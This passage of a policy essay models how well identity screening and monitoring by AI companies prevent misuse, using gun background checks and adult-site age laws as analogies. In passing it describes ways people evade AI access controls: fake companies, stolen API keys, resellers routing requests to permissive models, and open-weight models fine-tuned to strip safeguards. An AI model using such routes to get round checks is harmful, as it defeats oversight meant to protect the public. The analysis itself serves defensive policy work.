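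*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* avoids many of these problems by following what individual people browsed. By then 25 states had passed such laws, and prominent sites, including Pornhub, had responded by restricting access for everyone in those states. Total time on adult sites fell by only about 10 per cent. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, the new pattern was as follows:

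- 50 hours had always been on sites that never restricted access;
- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites through VPNs;
- 10 hours moved from the restricted sites to unrestricted ones;
- 10 hours disappeared.

The restrictions therefore affected 50 hours, of which 40 continued in some form, so displacement measured in hours was 80 per cent (*s* = 0.8). The share of people who got around the restrictions may have been lower, because the heaviest users had the most reason to get a VPN.

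That figure is a poor guide to what a passport check by an AI company would do. The sites blocked whole states, and some visitors might have agreed to an age check if the sites had offered one. A VPN can get someone past a location block but not a passport check. Free adult sites are also close substitutes for one another, whereas someone who switches from a leading AI service to an open-weight model gets one that is only as capable as older leading models, and may have to find the hardware to run it.

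## When screening prevents misuse and when it moves it

Counts of refused gun buyers and banned AI accounts leave out how many misusers the check never covered and what the refused people did next. A short formula includes both:

share of misuse prevented = *L* × *D* × (1 − *S* × *Q*)

- *L* is the share of would-be misusers whom the screening criteria cover, such as killers with a felony conviction or hackers in a barred country.
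- *D* is the share of those people whom the check actually stops. Counterfeit driving licences and stolen API keys lower it.
- *S* is the share of the people stopped who find a substitute, in other words displacement.
- *Q* is how much harm the substitute allows, relative to the original. For someone refused a pistol, another pistol has a *Q* of about 1 and a knife has a much lower one.

*Q* is closely related to what AI researchers call marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses that term for the additional risk from open models, compared with what people could already do without them.

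A company can raise *L* and *D* by asking for more documents, but even a perfect check prevents only 1 − *S* × *Q* of the misuse. If 90 per cent of the people it stops find a substitute 90 per cent as good, such a check prevents 19 per cent.

The shares of amateur and skilled misusers should be weighted by the harm each group would do. Suppose half of misusers are amateurs and half are skilled, and screening prevents 64 per cent of the harm from amateurs and 5 per cent of the harm from skilled misusers. If the skilled half would do nine-tenths of the harm, screening prevents only about 11 per cent of the total. The formula also covers only misuse that would otherwise have gone through the screened service, and most armed offenders would never have gone to a gun shop.

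To include deterrence, let *A* be the share of would-be misusers who never apply because they expect the check to stop or identify them. If they find substitutes as often as refused people do, the share prevented becomes (*A* + (1 − *A*) × *L* × *D*) × (1 − *S* × *Q*), where *L* and *D* now describe the people who still apply. A check can deter people who aren't on any list, because a scammer with no record may still not want to show a passport. Deterrence therefore adds most where the criteria cover few misusers, but it can't raise the share prevented above 1 − *S* × *Q*.

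### Estimates from gun research

For felons and homicide, *L* is about 0.4. Cook and colleagues found that 43 per cent of people arrested for homicide in Illinois had a recent felony conviction. Vittes and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the armed prisoners they classified were already prohibited from having guns.

Barring a small group prevents little of the harm unless its members are extremely dangerous. In *Simulating the bounds of plausibility*, Keyes, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) used a computer model of 800,000 New Yorkers to test the effect of barring various groups from owning guns for five years. The smallest group, 0.23 per cent of adults, was people with a psychiatric hospitalisation or an alcohol-related conviction. Barring all of them cut gun homicide by less than 5 per cent. Effectively barring 12 per cent of people with other convictions, a group ten times as large,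 cut it by 5 per cent. That is roughly the same number of people, so in this simulation the number who lost their guns mattered more than which group they belonged to.

*D* is harder to estimate. In the Vittes study, prohibited prisoners had bought from dealers about a fifth as often as eligible ones, which gives a *D* of about 0.8. The true figure could be lower, because people with criminal records seem to have avoided dealers even before background checks existed.

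No gun study measures *S* and *Q* separately, but the California study of violent misdemeanants gives a rough value for their product. Buyers' hazard of arrest for a gun or violent crime was 1.29 times that of refused people, so the refused group did about 78 per cent as much harm as it would have with the guns (interval 63 to 96 per cent). That harm includes violence with knives, bare hands and guns from other sources. *Q* should be lower for killings by people who don't find another gun. *Research needs related to firearm rights restoration* cites a finding that the odds of death in a violent incident more than double when a gun is present.

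*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, the study of adult websites, gives nearly the same value for *S* × *Q*, since about 80 per cent of the restricted hours continued elsewhere or through VPNs. The match is a coincidence, but two other findings may be useful for AI. Almost all of the switching was to the two largest sites that ignored the law, and adults under 25 were less likely to give up than those aged 25 to 44. If refused AI users are mostly young and good with computers, *S* is probably high.

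Multiplying the gun estimates (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.22) suggests that background checks prevent about 7 per cent of the violence by people who would otherwise buy from a dealer. Only about a fifth of armed offenders would do so, which reduces the effect to about 1.4 per cent of all gun violence. Ludwig and Cook could not have detected an effect that small in their national comparison. The estimate leaves out deterrence and any effect on trafficking.

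### Three AI cases

Nobody has measured these terms for an AI service, so every value in the table is illustrative. The "later" rows assume that open-weight models have nearly caught up with the restricted model and become easier to use.

| Misuse | *L* | *D* | *S* | *Q* | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud, now | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2% |
| Mass fraud, later | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5% |
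| Advanced cyberattack, now | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 47% |
| Advanced cyberattack, later | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Biological weapon, now | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 53% |
| Biological weapon, later | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 19% |

Screening does almost nothing against mass fraud because scam messages don't require a leading model. Few scammers are on any list, and those who are can switch accounts. Even a perfect check would prevent only 14.5 per cent of the harm. Banks and messaging services are better placed to stop the fraud because they see the payments and the victims.

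For cyberattacks, *L* is high because verified access excludes everyone who hasn't shown a good reason for using the tools. The criteria miss only people with genuine credentials and bad intentions. *D* is lower because applicants can lie. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes a hacking group that created entire fake companies, with AI-generated websites, GitHub accounts and email systems. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026), a personal newsletter, relays a report by the security company CrowdStrike on someone who stole data from South Korean banks. He had asked an AI assistant to write a CV presenting him as a security researcher and listing the results of that campaign as his experience.

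The value of *Q* depends on which restricted model the comparison uses. GLM-5.3 was almost as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model of April 2026, so *Q* relative to that model had reached about 0.9 by August. *Q* is presumably lower relative to Anthropic's newest model. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the first kind of target "fixed-capability" and the second "frontier". A hospital running old software is in danger from a fixed capability, which soon becomes cheap and widely available. A well-defended bank may be in danger only from the latest models, so screening can keep protecting it as long as closed models stay ahead.

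Attackers also combine tools. According to Avis, the man behind the South Korean thefts used a free Chinese hacking tool together with commercial models, including Claude. If Anthropic had refused him, he would have lost one of his tools, and his *Q* would have been between 0 and 1.

*S* and *Q* are the most doubtful values in the biological case. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced people because running the largest open-weight models takes resources and expertise. However, the virologists banned by Anthropic didn't need to run a model themselves, because they had a reseller who could send their requests to a more permissive one. The only direct comparison of open and closed models, from 2025, found almost no difference in laboratory troubleshooting. If *Q* is already 1, the share prevented now is 40 per cent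 instead of 53.

An experiment could measure *Q*. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a March 2026 study that compared how well novices performed biosecurity tasks with access to several leading models and with only internet search. Adding a third group with an open-weight model would show how much of the advantage a user refused access could recover.

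Stricter identity checks can't make up for a good substitute. In the later cyberattack row, raising *D* from 0.8 to 1 increases the share prevented from 14 to 17 per cent. Returning *Q* to 0.5 would increase it to 40 per cent.

### False refusals

Suppose an AI company has 10 million users, 100 of whom are misusers, and checks them all against a list. If the check wrongly matches 1 per cent of innocent users, the company refuses about 100,000 innocent people. Even if the check catches every misuser, only about one refusal in a thousand is correct. For half the refusals to be correct, the false-match rate would have to be one in 100,000.

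Most gun denials are correct, but most refusals of AI customers could be wrong, largely because dangerous AI users are much rarer than prohibited gun buyers. If a tenth of the gun denials in 2021 were mistakes, the false-match rate was about 0.17 per cent. At the same rate, screening in the AI example would wrongly refuse about 17,000 customers to catch 100 misusers.

The company could run a second check before refusing a customer whose name matches. That check has to use different information, because searching for the same name again would repeat the mistake. If it wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the innocent matches, the company would still refuse about 1,000 innocent people.

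Checking fewer people helps more. Suppose 10,000 users ask for help with attack code, including 50 of the misusers. With the original 1 per cent error rate, the company wrongly refuses about 100 people, who can still use the ordinary model. This is a strong reason to prefer verified access for risky capabilities over identity checks for everyone.

Bans based on location and behaviour are also sometimes mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. About 11 per cent of appeals succeeded, up from 3 per cent. The success rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it became more willing to correct them.

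### How AI services differ from guns

AI companies have no equivalent of a criminal record. Criminal records miss unreported and unsolved crimes and implicate some innocent people, according to *Criminal charge history, handgun purchasing, and demographic characteristics of legal handgun purchasers*. These errors probably vary by race. Criminal records still help predict violence. *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime* reports that among people who legally bought a handgun in California in 2001, those with an earlier arrest for simple assault had four times the risk of a later arrest for violent crime. Nobody appears to have published a similar figure for anything an AI company can learn about a new customer.

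Copying a model costs almost nothing, so someone who has downloaded one can keep it and give copies to friends, whereas an offender who gets rid of a gun has to find another. People have also removed safeguards for others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *S* will therefore tend to rise. Computing power still costs money, so the companies that rent it out are the closest equivalent to gun dealers in this market.

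Models also cross borders more easily than guns. When states had different gun laws, distance gave some protection, and waiting periods seem to have worked better in counties far from a state without one. Congress could also reduce the differences between states by passing a national law, as it did with the Brady Act in 1993. Distance does not slow a download, however, and Congress has no authority over the Chinese developers who publish the best open-weight models, so an American screening law would resemble a state gun law more than the Brady Act.

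### Monitoring after access

An AI company receives every request a customer makes and can refuse the next one, whereas a gun dealer doesn't see what a customer does with the gun. California comes closest to monitoring gun owners, because it looks for people who own guns despite being banned from having them. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that nearly 19,000 such people had almost 50,000 guns on 1 February 2015, and that special officers try to recover the weapons. The state can learn that an owner has been convicted of a crime, but it can't see him planning one.

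Let *M* be the share of misuse that monitoring stops among people who get past the check. The share prevented is then (*L* × *D* + (1 − *L* × *D*) × *M*) × (1 − *S* × *Q*). With *M* at 0.5, the share prevented rises from 47 to 56 per cent for cyberattacks and from 2 to 8 per cent for fraud. Monitoring adds most where screening is weakest, since it can catch people who are not on any list.

Screening customers and monitoring their use make each other more effective. Verifying identity makes it harder for a banned user to return, and asking customers to state their purpose lets reviewers compare it with their requests. Monitoring gives the company a record of each customer's behaviour, which it lacked at sign-up.

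Monitoring requires the company to see and keep what customers write. Anthropic lets organisations in its cybersecurity programme opt out of this for internal work if they already have an exemption. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that its more permissive models may come with limits for customers whose data it doesn't retain, and for those who use the models through another company's platform. Those limits are sensible because the company can't see what an unmonitored customer does after vetting, much as a gun seller can't see what a buyer does after leaving the shop.

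A ban also ends the monitoring. If a banned user can do more harm once nobody is watching him, *Q* is greater than 1.

### Verified access as a permit

Verified access resembles a gun permit more than a dealer's check. The applicant must provide evidence, the decision can take weeks, and approval covers continuing use instead of a single purchase. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving its focus from what models can do to who gets access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders preferential access to AI for cybersecurity, suggests background checks on named staff and requiring holders to renew their approval regularly.

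Estimates of how much permit laws reduce gun homicide range from 11 to 28 per cent, but these figures can't be applied to AI. A permit law binds every seller in the state, including private ones, while verified access binds only the company that requires it. The closest gun equivalent would be one chain of shops demanding permits in a state where no other seller has to. Permits may also work partly by making people wait during a crisis, and a two-week wait is unlikely to stop someone who has been planning a cyberattack for months.

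The deterrent effect on straw buyers is more likely to carry over to AI services, because Anthropic has rules against the equivalent. An organisation in the higher tiers that exceeds its number of approved users loses the special access in all its workspaces. A security firm needs separate approval before using the programme for clients, and may not yet offer a product that lets clients prompt the model themselves. The higher tiers don't allow API keys at all. The lowest tier allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not allow any. A stolen key to one of these accounts therefore works for a week at most, while the French-speaking hacker worked for a month with keys stolen from ordinary customers.

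These rules, like gun permits, do less to stop a legitimate user with bad intentions. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends giving verified scientists access to some restricted material, but lists shared credentials, fake identities and the difficulty of verifying intent as obstacles.

### The case for screening and the case against it

The best reason to screen is to gain time. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders lower *Q* by using that time well. If software companies use the strongest models to fix flaws before an equally capable open-weight model appears, a hacker who switches to the open one will find fewer flaws to exploit. The benefit can then last after the capability has spread.

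But six months is not long for a hospital or power company to replace old systems, and screening alone does not make them do it. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short or the changes too difficult. Vetting that shuts out small defenders also wastes some of the time it gains.

For biological weapons, the possible harm is so large that preventing even a small share of it could be worth a lot of inconvenience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of AI services carries a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, and screening that prevented 19 per cent of them would save 190. But this argument can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough. It also supports other measures, some of which may work better. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders whichever AI model was used,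 so switching to a better open-weight model doesn't exempt a customer from the check. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that customers can evade it by splitting up orders or using AI to redesign the sequences, and that no binding rules require companies to verify who is buying.

Opponents of screening can answer that it burdens honest users while misusers move to models nobody monitors. Toner argues that efforts to stop a fixed capability from spreading become more invasive and less effective over time, because reproducing it keeps getting cheaper. A government determined to keep *S* low would eventually have to monitor everyone with a good graphics card. Identity checks also create data worth stealing. Kolas (2026) points out in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that even systems that give a website only a proof of age create such data, because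 they require an earlier identity check.

These objections are persuasive against checking everyone's identity and against restricting a capability that people can already download. They are much weaker against vetting a few thousand applicants for a model that no open-weight model can match, since those people chose to apply and keep the ordinary service if the company refuses them. The companies could address the worry about permanent restrictions by saying in advance when the restrictions will end. For example, they could stop vetting applicants for a restricted model once an open-weight model matches it in independent hacking tests, and continue vetting only for stronger models.
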